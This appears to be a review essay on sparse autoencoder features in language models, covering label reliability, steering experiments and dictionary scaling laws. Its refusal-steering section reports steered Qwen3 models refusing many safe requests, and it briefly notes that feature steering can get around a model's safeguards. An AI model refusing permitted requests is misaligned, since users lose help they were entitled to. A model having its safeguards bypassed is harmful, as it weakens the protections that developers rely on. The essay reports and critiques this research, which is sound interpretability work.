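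Average scores were much steadier. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. So the average for a whole dictionary can be repeatable even though the ranking of its features isn't. The ranking matters to people who want to steer or monitor a model, because they have to pick particular features. Comparisons between SAE designs are also unreliable. The random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, and the design accounted for less than 7%.

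Fuzzing, the test that agreed best with people in the study by Paulo and colleagues, did badly here even when only the wording of the label changed. The exact numbers are only a rough guide, because van der Ben and colleagues used one layer of each model and one scorer, and because a low value can partly mean that the features were about equally easy to describe, which makes any ranking of them mostly noise. Choosing a feature because it scored well once would still be unwise.

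Even a repeatable score wouldn't show that the feature reflects anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and spread. The resulting networks can't do anything useful with text. They trained SAEs on these networks' activations, labelled 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

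The scores for the random and trained networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random network scored lower in the smallest, which fits what Bricken and colleagues found with their one-layer model. As a control, Heap and colleagues ran trained models while giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The features from this control scored close to chance.

The control suggests a likely explanation, which is that a random network still starts from the same vector each time it processes the same token. If enough of that vector survives the later layers, an SAE can learn a feature for the token, and a label such as "the word 'return'" is easy to get right. The random networks' features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represented something more abstract.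 Heap and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open.

They conclude that a high average score doesn't by itself show that an SAE has recovered anything the model learned to compute. They recommend routinely comparing SAEs with ones trained on random networks, and measuring how abstract the features are. Their conclusion seems right to me only if we separate whether a label is accurate from whether the feature is important. The labels for the random networks may be perfectly accurate, but the experiment undermines the inference from an accurate label to an important feature.

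### What a feature does

So far this section has covered when a feature is active, but the feature's effect on the model can be quite different. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. No simple description covers the texts that activate it, and its label got a detection score of only 0.6.

To describe such features, they turn the feature up, let the model write, and have an explainer describe the change. The intervention score then measures how much more likely a scorer model finds that description after reading the steered text:

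score = average log p(label | steered text) − average log p(label | ordinary text)

If an intervention raises the label's probability from 0.001 to 0.008, the intervention score is ln 8, or about 2.1. Scores can be compared fairly only between interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount, because a strong enough intervention makes the model repeat one thing over and over, which is easy to describe. In the layer tested, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. Some features that look meaningless from their inputs are therefore easy to describe by their effects.

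*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses a feature's effects on the model's output to write its label. One feature in the paper is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but turning it up makes the model write about war. The two observations together, but neither alone, suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

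They use two methods to find a feature's effects. One, VocabProj, compares the feature's direction with the vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens:

w = W_U v

Here v is the feature's direction, after the model's usual normalisation, and W_U has one row per token. Each entry of w is the amount the feature adds to one token's score. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the row for "war" is (1, 2) and the row for "soup" is (2, −1). Then the feature adds 2.2 to the score for "war" and 0.4 to the score for "soup". An explainer then describes the tokens with the highest and lowest entries in w. The other method, TokenChange, clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most.

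Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well labels describe both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. For the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passes if the first five activate it more on average. For the output test, a judge reads three sets of steered text, only one of which comes from steering the feature, and picks the set that best matches the label. Across thousands of features from Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 small, labels based on top-activating examples generally did better on the input test, and labels based on the feature's effects did better on the output test, often by large margins, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the sources did best on both. The input test is lenient, since a vague label can pass even if the five matching sentences activate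 the feature only slightly more, but this doesn't affect the main finding that the two kinds of label capture different things.

Descriptions of features' effects also helped the researchers find texts that activate supposedly dead features in Gemma 2, because knowing what a feature promotes suggests which texts to try.

### Reading features from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) interpret features without example texts or explainer models. They compare a feature's decoder column with the model's output tokens, as VocabProj does, and its encoder row with the model's input tokens. They call a feature "semantic" if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One semantic feature has "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust" among its top tokens.

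On the output side, an average of about 24% of features per layer qualified in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set so that half the features would pass each criterion at one reference layer. A feature for deception could also fail because "lie", "trick" and "fraud" aren't spelled alike, so the percentages aren't estimates of how many features mean something.

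The pattern across layers depends less on the cutoffs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features tied to output tokens rises from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The share tied to input tokens starts high but is negligible after the first third of the model. The best way to label a feature may therefore depend on its layer.

Liu and Deng checked the predictions by deleting features while the model ran. Deleting a semantic feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For a comparable feature that wasn't semantic, the change was 0.02 to 0.13.

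They also found features that direct attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. Some make a token attend to earlier tokens with a narrow set of other features, and others make a token more likely to attract attention from later ones. Deleting a feature of the first kind changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much, at the median, as deleting a comparable feature. A list of example texts might suggest a topic for such a feature, but it wouldn't reveal its effect on attention.

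### One feature at several strengths

Researchers often check a label by turning the feature up to one typical strength and seeing whether the output matches the label. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that one strength isn't enough. They steer features, alone and in groups, over a range of positive and negative strengths, and compare the results with those of equally strong steering in random directions.

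One clear example is a feature in Gemma 2 2B labeled "AI self-disclaimer". When asked questions such as what fascinates it, the model included a disclaimer about being an AI in 97% of its ordinary answers. Steering against the feature lowered this to 61%, a drop one would expect from the label. But all 36 steered answers also used a collective "we", compared with 6% of ordinary answers, which one would not expect from the label. The text was as varied as usual, so this wasn't just the model breaking down.

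A similar feature in Qwen3 1.7B gives weaker evidence. Turning it up replaced many of the disclaimers with musings about contemplation, but only 12 of 96 answers passed a check for low repetition and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic checks for loops and very short answers flagged none of the 96 steered answers as broken text.

Labels for single features can also miss what several features do together. Three Qwen features are labeled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of them at moderate strength left recipes and car instructions intact. Suppressing all three filled the instructions with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 answers. One tomato soup recipe, for example, listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+". Random changes that distorted the activations by the same amount produced such codes in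 6 of 2,400 answers. Suppressing one feature hard enough to cause that much distortion produced them in 1 of 90, which is too close to 7 of 72 to rule out that strength explains some of the difference.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's study is good evidence that a label can pass the usual check and still be incomplete, but nobody knows how often this happens. A screen of 50 Qwen features found no other clear case of a switch in style, though steering strong enough to change Qwen's style usually damaged its text too. The researchers also took their labels from a limited set of prompts, so examples from a larger body of text might have revealed the second behaviour.

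### Connections between features

Another way to find out what a feature means is to see what it connects to. An attribution graph maps how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the model's answer. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's 2025 work, in which the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph shows features for capitals and for states, then a feature for Texas, which makes the answer "Austin" more likely.

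The graph shows how a feature affects the model's output, which example texts can't show. A feature that is active on texts about Texas might only be responding to the word "Dallas". If it also raises the score for "Austin", together with a feature for capitals, it is more plausibly a step in working out the answer. Researchers can test this by suppressing the feature and checking whether "Austin" becomes less likely.

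These graphs use a cross-layer transcoder, a type of transcoder whose features can contribute to several later layers. Like any transcoder, it may produce the right output through a different computation from the model's. Someone also has to label every feature in the graph. If the "Texas" label came from a handful of top examples, the graph can make a wrong explanation look more convincing, because each step seems to support the others.

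### When people do the judging

In most studies with human participants, people judge whether a feature looks interpretable. In the comparison of SAE designs by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs without knowing which design it came from. For *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, raters judged 150 features from one model and 192 from another. These are tiny samples of the dictionaries, and the raters are often interpretability researchers. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the raters were two of the paper's authors. They looked at 30 features per SAE and warned that they might have been overconfident about some features and missed the more abstract meaning of others.

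Human ratings can still have the problem with top examples. The two authors used the 20 strongest examples of each feature, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed their raters examples from the full range of strengths.

A few studies have recruited outsiders. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had 16 students without specialist knowledge answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether features of an image model were interpretable, which took each student about two hours. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) started with 21 participants and asked them about only two features of an image model, one for bare branches and one for bodies of water, but this still took 25 minutes on average.

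Other studies use people to check the automated judges. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated the labelling and scoring of 30 features, and their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the judges agree, since two judges will match on most examples if a feature is inactive on most of them and both know it. The human and automated scores had a correlation of 0.74, which is decent but leaves real disagreement.

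Studies in which people use features to complete a task are even rarer. The closest is *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where participants spent two hours using a tool called SAEfarer to investigate a model that sorts news articles by topic. They looked for features associated with a label like "Sports", or with mistakes. Because the task was deliberately open-ended, the study provides evidence about how people explore features, but not about whether features help them understand a model better than an ordinary list of its errors would. This is a large gap in the evidence, because the method is meant to help people understand models.

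### Sixteen million labels

OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 has 16 million features. Labelling them all at one minute each would take a person about 267,000 hours, or 133 working years of 2,000 hours. Looking at weak examples and effects as well as the top texts would probably take more than a minute per feature.

Automated labelling is affordable. At the 2024 prices that Paulo and colleagues give, labelling all 16 million features would cost about $3,200. Testing the labels would cost far more. Even the cheaper test, detection with Llama 3.1 70B, would cost about $94,000, roughly thirty times as much as writing the labels, and the most expensive form of simulation would cost about $3 million. This makes it tempting to publish the labels untested.

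Someone also has to find the features that matter. Reading 16 million labels at five seconds each would take another 11 working years. People therefore use feature browsers, such as the public website Neuronpedia, to look up a feature's description and the texts that activate it. SAEfarer's browser lists features in a table that users can sort and filter, with each feature's activation rate, error rate and top example. This works well for people who already know what they're looking for.

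In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (March 2026), Marcílio-Jr and Eler present Concept Explorer, a tool for browsing features. It takes 36,864 features from the small language model SmolLM2 and has GPT-5 mini describe each one from its 16 strongest examples. It then converts the descriptions into vectors and places the features on a map, with similar descriptions close together. The top level shows a limited number of representative features, and selecting one reveals the features around it. In their case study, the researchers start from a region of punctuation features and work down to a rare feature for dashes and list markers.

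The map places each feature by its description, so its accuracy depends on the labels. The description of feature 11714 covers file types such as "yaml", abbreviations, and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", and sums them up as short tokens that look like identifiers. The feature is probably polysemantic, but its label makes it sound coherent, and the map places it under programming and symbols. Several other features have nearly identical descriptions, about decorative symbols that mark menus and lists, so a reader would have to check the example texts to tell them apart. Marcílio-Jr and Eler demonstrate the tool on their own examples and don't test whether it helps other people find features they would otherwise have missed.

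## Can people control a model by turning its features up or down?

People want to use features to control a model as well as to describe it, so that turning a feature up produces more of what its label describes and turning it down produces less. Steering often changes a model's output in a way that fits the feature's label, but it tends to change other things too. On the main benchmark for steering, a written instruction works far better.

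### What steering does to an activation

Researchers often steer by clamping, which holds a feature at a strength they choose. Suppose feature i has the direction dᵢ and a strength of zᵢ on some token. Clamping it to c changes the activation x to

x′ = x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

and the model carries on from x′. The feature in the first worked example had the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 2 on the activation (1.2, 1.6). Clamping it to 5 adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (1.8, 2.4), so the activation becomes (3.0, 4.0). Clamping it to 0 deletes the feature. In this case that leaves (0, 0), because the feature accounted for the whole activation.

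The formula starts from the original x, not the SAE's reconstruction of it, because models get worse at predicting text when they run on reconstructions. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe the usual way to avoid this problem. They compute the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, change one number in the code from zᵢ to c, decode the result, and add e back. Adding e restores everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the edited activation differs from the original only by (c − zᵢ)dᵢ.

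Some researchers add a fixed amount of the direction instead:

x′ = x + αdᵢ

With α = 3, this also turns (1.2, 1.6) into (3.0, 4.0). The two methods give different results on other tokens, because clamping gives the feature the same strength everywhere while addition preserves the differences between tokens. For example, the feature has a strength of 0 on a token with the activation (0.8, −0.6). Clamping the feature to 5 gives (3.8, 3.4), while adding 3 gives (2.6, 1.8).

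Weak steering may not visibly change the output, because the model chooses its next token by comparing scores. In the earlier example of a feature that promotes the word "war", each unit of steering strength added 2.2 to the score for "war" and 0.4 to the score for "soup", a difference of 1.8. Suppose that "soup" starts 3 points ahead, that the model always picks the highest score, and that no later layer alters these effects. One unit of steering leaves "soup" ahead, but two units put "war" ahead by 0.6 and change the output.

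Turning a feature up very high overwhelms the other information in the activation. Most language models rescale an activation to a standard length before passing it to the next block, so the effect of each part depends on its size relative to the whole. Suppose an activation also contains unrelated information, such as the grammar of the sentence, as a part of length 1 at right angles to the feature's direction. After the activation is rescaled to a length of 1, that part has a length of 0.71 if the feature was at 1, 0.20 if it was at 5, and 0.10 if it was at 10. Later layers then receive little information besides the feature, and the text may become repetitive or stop making sense.

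### The Golden Gate Bridge experiment

The best-known example of steering comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024), which reported on dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. One feature in the largest dictionary is active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and on pictures of it, even though the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers clamped this feature to ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then briefly let the public talk to a version with the feature turned up, called Golden Gate Claude.

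One feature is active on bugs in code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. Turning it up on a correct program made the model invent an error message. Turning it far down on a faulty program made the model predict the output the program would have had without the bug. When a small addition was also made to the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the code correctly, although Templeton and colleagues warn that this result depends on the details of the prompt. Another feature is active on functions that add numbers. Clamping it on in code that did something else made the model act as though the code were doing addition.

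These are good tests of what the features do. Templeton and colleagues had interpreted the features only from the inputs that activate them, and then steered on prompts where the features were inactive. Features that the model doesn't use wouldn't have had these effects. But the researchers chose features with fairly clear meanings and showed examples of the effects, without measuring how often they occurred or what else changed. They also note that steering can get around a model's safeguards.

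### Steering against social bias

A few months later, Anthropic researchers tested whether steering could make a more useful change than having a model think it is a bridge, without damaging the rest of the model. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes their work on 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias or political views. They steered by addition, with factors from −20 to 20, and gave the steered models two tests of general and medical knowledge, along with tests of bias and political opinion.

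All 29 features had about the same usable range, from −5 to 5. Accuracy on the knowledge tests changed little within this range but fell sharply outside it, where some versions of the model became unusable.

Within the usable range, a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" gave the most encouraging results. Raising its factor from 0 to 5 lowered the overall score on a test of social bias by about 3%, the age bias score by 17%, and the disability bias score by 7%. The model answered as many questions correctly as before. A feature for neutrality also reduced bias in all nine of the test's categories, perhaps with a slight loss of accuracy.

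The feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" had less predictable effects. Raising its factor from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10%, although a reader might expect awareness of bias to reduce it. The label was based on texts that activate the feature, so it described the feature's topic but not whether raising the factor would increase or reduce bias. The same change also increased age bias by 13%, a side effect larger than the effect on gender bias.

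Something similar happened with political questions. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the model's anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. The anti-abortion feature doesn't appear to activate on texts about immigration, so nobody could have predicted this from reading the texts that activate it.

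One explanation is that the model has learned which political views tend to go together. In a small comparison, the researchers found that prompting had about as many effects on the wrong topic as steering did. If that holds up, some of these side effects come from the model's associations between topics, and a cleaner dictionary wouldn't remove them. One problem with the experiment is that the researchers steered the model while it processed the question as well as while it answered, which may have changed how it interpreted the question. Another is that they drew only ten answers per question, so small differences such as the 3% drop in overall bias may be partly noise.

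### How steering compares with other methods

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues published *AXBENCH*, a much larger comparison of SAEs with several other ways of controlling a model. They used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per task. In the steering test, the model receives an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem". The steering method has to make the model include a given concept, such as baseball, while still following the instruction.

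A judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The harmonic mean pulls the overall score toward the lowest of the three. An answer with 2 for fluency, 2 for following the instruction and 1 for the concept scores 1.5, and an answer with 0 for any of them scores 0. This suits a test of steering, since too little steering leaves out the concept and too much ruins the text.

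| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model reads | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a small edit learned from examples | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | All of the model's weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | Activations, by adding one direction | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Activations, by adding one direction | 0.165 |

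Prompting scored highest by a wide margin, and every kind of fine-tuning also scored far higher than SAEs. If each successful answer scored 1.5 and every other answer scored 0, roughly 60% of answers would succeed with prompting and 11% with SAE features. Wu and colleagues also tried clamping the SAE features, the method behind Golden Gate Claude, and that scored even lower, at 0.088.

Difference of means is a useful comparison because it steers the same way as the SAE and differs only in how it finds the direction. It takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. If the averages were (1.5, 1.8) and (0.9, 1.0), the direction would be (0.6, 0.8), the same as in the SAE example above. Unlike SAE training, this method needs labelled examples, so a slightly worse direction from an SAE might be acceptable.

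But both methods scored much lower than LoReFT, which also changes activations. So activations can be a reasonable place to intervene. The lower scores seem to come from adding the same direction on every token. LoReFT learns from examples how to edit each activation based on what it contains.

The benchmark only measures how well steering adds a concept to a piece of writing, which is different from making a model less biased or more honest. Neuronpedia's labels for the SAE features can also be wrong about what a feature does, so a low score could mean that a feature steers badly, or that it steers well toward something other than its label. Two groups have since argued that SAEs would do better with different features.

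### Choosing features by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate features that recognise a concept in the model's input from features that bring it out in the model's output. As in VocabProj, they start from the tokens whose scores a feature's direction raises most. A feature gets a high input score if these tokens match the text that activates it, and a high output score if they match what the model writes with the feature turned up.

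A feature can have a high input score and a low output score, or the reverse. Arad and colleagues found that features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. People who choose features by reading the texts that activate them are therefore using the less helpful measure. The researchers tested only Gemma 2 models and steered with one feature at a time.

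Dropping every feature with a low output score is a fair way to improve steering, because a user can test a feature's effects before relying on it. But it may also change what researchers are testing. Wu and colleagues tested whether someone who wants a particular concept can get it. After the low-scoring features are dropped, researchers learn only how well the remaining ones steer, which doesn't help a user whose concept had only a poor feature.

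Steering with several features at once doesn't make it easier to choose which ones to use. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) compares methods that rank features by importance and steer with the top k. Success on three tasks didn't rise steadily with k for any of the methods, because at some point the extra features did little or made things worse. The paper also tests replacing the lower half of each top-k set with random features ranked nearby. For k = 10, this means keeping the top five and drawing the other five from places 6 to 15. Some of these mixed sets steered better than the original ten. With many random sets, a few would probably do better by luck, so this is weaker evidence than the lack of steady improvement with k, but both results suggest that the rankings are only a rough guide.

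### Can sparse autoencoders beat simple baselines after all?

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published the most direct reply to AxBench. With their choice of features, SAEs came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, but prompting still did better. The paper's full title makes a stronger claim, that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

Their method begins with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. For each feature, they measure the share of a post's tokens on which it is active. If that share is above a threshold, they treat it as a prediction that the post has a given tag. They then look for pairs of features and tags where these predictions are mostly right. They penalise false alarms heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, one false alarm counts as much as about ten missed posts under their settings, which favours features that are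 active on very little besides the topic.

Three filters then narrow down the pairs of features and tags. A tag must occur at least 50 times, the feature must reach a minimum output score on the measure from Arad and colleagues, and only the 50 best pairs are kept. These filters remove almost all candidates, since a dictionary of 131,000 features and a site with 100 common tags would give 13 million possible pairs.

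The main differences from AxBench are as follows:

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 2 9B |
| Labels | Existing ones from Neuronpedia | Stack Exchange tags |
| Features | Ones with existing labels | The 50 best matches to a tag |
| Steering | Addition, with clamping as a variant | Clamping |
| Prompting | Tested on the benchmark's concepts | Tested again on the new tags |
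| LoRA | Trained and tested on the benchmark's concepts | Score copied from AxBench |

Copying the LoRA score is the biggest problem with the comparison. The new labels seem easier, because prompting also scored higher on them than it had in AxBench. LoRA might have improved too if Jørgensen and Hansen had run it on the same labels. Instead, they compare SAEs on a hand-picked set of easy concepts with LoRA on concepts not chosen to suit it. The SAE score is close to LoRA's and far above the 0.239 for difference of means, but that method would also need retesting on the Stack Exchange tags.

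Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a strength separately for each feature. They present this as a change from AxBench, which they believe used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength for each concept in AxBench, so this may not be a difference. Steering can take a lot of testing. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths with 20 instructions each, which is 400 answers for every feature.

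The comparison within their study is more convincing. They reproduced AxBench's poor result by steering with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia labels. Features that their method selected did better, even with the Neuronpedia labels and without the test of output effects. So feature selection matters, and AxBench's score underestimates what a well-chosen feature can do. The dictionary's sparsity made little difference.

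With the new labels, steering was nearly as good as prompting at getting the concept into the answer. Most of the remaining gap in overall scores must therefore come from steered answers that were less fluent or ignored the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "*controlled* damage" and consider it better suited to research than to products. They also found that the judge sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to text on a closely related topic, or even on the right one. In a small trial, students scored somewhat more generously than the judge, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

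Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn how models represent concepts. But prompting is the easiest way to get a particular output, such as a poem about baseball, so someone who just wants that output has no reason to ignore it.

### Steering a model toward refusing

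Refusal is harder to steer than baseball, because the model should refuse some requests and help with others. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues found that steering Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini toward refusal also made it refuse safe requests more often and lowered its scores on general benchmarks.

The pattern was similar in newer models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models as a case study for their new collection of SAEs. They ran each model on one example of an assistant declining to help with hacking, found the features active on at least five of the example's tokens, and used the one that worked best. The figures below are refusal rates before and after steering.

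| Test set | Requests | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Unsafe | 59.5% → 76.0% | 68.5% → 95.0% |
| XSTest | Safe | 4.4% → 9.6% | 3.2% → 51.6% |
| WildGuard | Unsafe | 26.3% → 40.1% | 40.5% → 54.9% |
| WildGuard | Safe | 4.3% → 18.3% | 4.4% → 30.7% |
| Mixed set | Unsafe | 41.7% → 66.7% | 76.0% → 93.0% |
| Mixed set | Safe | 0.9% → 10.6% | 0.8% → 28.5% |

He and colleagues were trying to make the models refuse requests whether or not they were harmful, so by their own standard the rise in refusals of safe requests is partly a success. But steering would be a poor safety measure, because it made the 4B model refuse 53 more of XSTest's 200 unsafe requests and 121 more of its 250 safe ones. The researchers didn't test whether an instruction to refuse dangerous requests would have done better.

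They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a short list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". An answer that begins "As an AI, I don't have a favourite, but" and then helps the user would count too, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower. Steering with a random feature didn't raise refusals of unsafe requests, which shows that the choice of feature mattered. As steering strength increased, refusals of unsafe requests rose, peaked at a coefficient of about 0.3 to 0.5, and then fell almost to zero as the steering disrupted the model. Each study has its own scale, so these coefficients can't be compared with Anthropic's range of −5 to 5 or with the values of 100 to 575 that Jørgensen and Hansen tried.

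Goyal and Daumé propose a useful way to check for this kind of damage by separating three things that steering should preserve. For example, a model steered to stop refusing safe requests should still write fluently and do unrelated tasks, still refuse harmful requests, and still refuse them when they look different from those in the original test. Anthropic's knowledge tests covered the first. He and colleagues tested a version of the second when they used safe requests to check steering toward more refusal. Few of the experiments described so far include anything like the third, although users will send requests that the testers never thought of.

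He and colleagues conclude that larger models respond more strongly to steering, because the 4B model refused a larger share of unsafe requests. But it also started from higher refusal rates. Steering increased refusals of unsafe requests more in the 4B model on XSTest, about equally on WildGuard, and less on the mixed set, where the 4B model had less room to improve. On safe requests, the 4B model did respond more strongly every time, which is the opposite of what a developer would want.

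Better evidence on how size affects steering comes from a study of concept vectors published in *Science* in February 2026, which also found larger models more steerable. A concept vector is a direction researchers learn from examples of a concept chosen in advance, much as in difference of means. The result suggests that steering in general won't stop working as models grow, but it doesn't show that SAE dictionaries will provide good directions for larger models. The 4B model's refusals of safe requests also suggest that a model can be more steerable without being easier to steer precisely.

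### What steering offers that a prompt does not

Goodfire, an interpretability company, used to offer an interface and a programming service that let people steer Llama 3, an open model from Meta, with SAE features they hadn't had to train themselves. *Mind the coherence gap* compares Goodfire's Auto Steer method with ordinary prompting on a range of behaviours, and reports that steering showed promise but had serious trouble keeping the text coherent. By February 2026 Goodfire had retired both the interface and the service. This removed one of the easiest ways to try feature steering, though it doesn't prove that steering failed.

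One reason a user might still want to steer with features is finer control. A feature's strength can be raised by a small amount or set below zero, while there is no obvious way to make an instruction 20% stronger. In practice, this control is less precise than it looks, because the usable range is often narrow and side effects don't necessarily shrink along with the intended effect.

Steering also doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, which could be valuable if a model ignores its instructions or a user later talks it out of them. None of the comparisons above tested these cases. AxBench used ordinary instructions that gave the model no reason to resist, so its results don't provide much evidence about how steering would compare with prompting when the user wants something different from whoever wrote the instructions.

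A third advantage of feature steering is that it needs no labelled examples of the desired behaviour, unlike difference of means and fine-tuning. Anthropic's researchers mention this advantage, but also note that steering requires training an SAE and changing the activations while the model runs. The advantage is also smaller if the user needs labelled data to find a good feature, as Jørgensen and Hansen did.

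The most solid use of steering is probably in research. If turning up a feature makes a model talk about bridges, that is evidence that the feature has something to do with bridges. Using a prompt to make the model talk about bridges provides no such evidence. Jørgensen and Hansen value steering mainly because it can expose mistakes in labels that come only from example texts, since those labels might reflect a quirk of the texts. An experiment has to cover more than one strength and include a check for unexpected changes, or it can miss effects such as the collective "we" that appeared when researchers turned down Gemma's "AI self-disclaimer" feature.

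## Do feature dictionaries keep up as models grow?

Most labelling and steering experiments so far have used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some open models now have a trillion. As models grow, dictionaries could become too hard to train, capture less of what the model represents, or have features that are harder to read. Dictionaries have been trained even on a trillion-parameter model. The evidence on how much they capture is less encouraging, because larger models need larger dictionaries and part of the error seems to remain however large the dictionary gets. There is very little evidence on whether features stay readable in larger models.

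### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

In 2024 Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models with GPT-4's design, up to GPT-4 itself. They fitted scaling laws to the results, which are formulas that predict the error of a training run from its size. The basic form is

error = a·n^(−b) + e

Here n is the number of features, a sets the overall level, and b sets how fast the error falls as the dictionary grows. The last term, e, is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain even with an infinitely large dictionary. Gao and colleagues weren't sure at first that e should be above zero, but including it made the formula fit much better. One possible reason is that activations contain some unstructured noise that no reasonable number of features could describe.

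Their full formula for GPT-4 also includes k, the number of features that the TopK rule keeps on each token:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An L of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an L of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The first term shrinks as n grows. The second term doesn't contain n at all, so it is the floor. With k = 32, the formula simplifies to about 1.49·n^(−0.163) + 0.199, which gives these errors:

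| Features | Part that shrinks | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 trillion | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The last two rows extrapolate the trend far beyond any dictionary in the study. Even at 16 million features, about two thirds of the predicted error is floor, meaning error that adding features cannot remove. Halving the rest takes about 70 times as many features. Keeping more features active on each token lowers the floor slowly, to 0.18 at k = 128, but gives people more features to read.

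The same study gives the most direct evidence on model size. With k held constant, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. So a developer who trains a bigger model and keeps the old dictionary size should expect to capture less of the model, and adding features will help less than it did for the smaller one.

Reconstruction error doesn't show how much the missing part affects the model's performance. The earlier figure for GPT-4 gives some idea of the effect. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations at just one layer, GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The comparison doesn't show which abilities GPT-4 lost, and they could be the ones that set it apart from weaker models.

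OpenAI estimated, without deriving the figure, that full coverage might take billions or trillions of features. The scaling laws give an idea of how much compute that would take. On GPT-4, the number of tokens an SAE needed before it stopped improving grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. A billion features is about 60 times as many as 16 million, so if that trend held, training would take about 15 times as many tokens. Compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so the whole run would need about 900 times as much. Gao and colleagues warn that the trend can't continue forever, because each feature would get less and less data to learn from.

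### Which concepts get a feature

A dictionary can have a low average error and still miss rare concepts, because a concept that occurs once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to the average. Templeton and colleagues therefore checked which concepts had features in each of their three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

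The dictionaries differed less in working features than these sizes suggest. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many working ones. All three explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations and averaged fewer than 300 active features per token.

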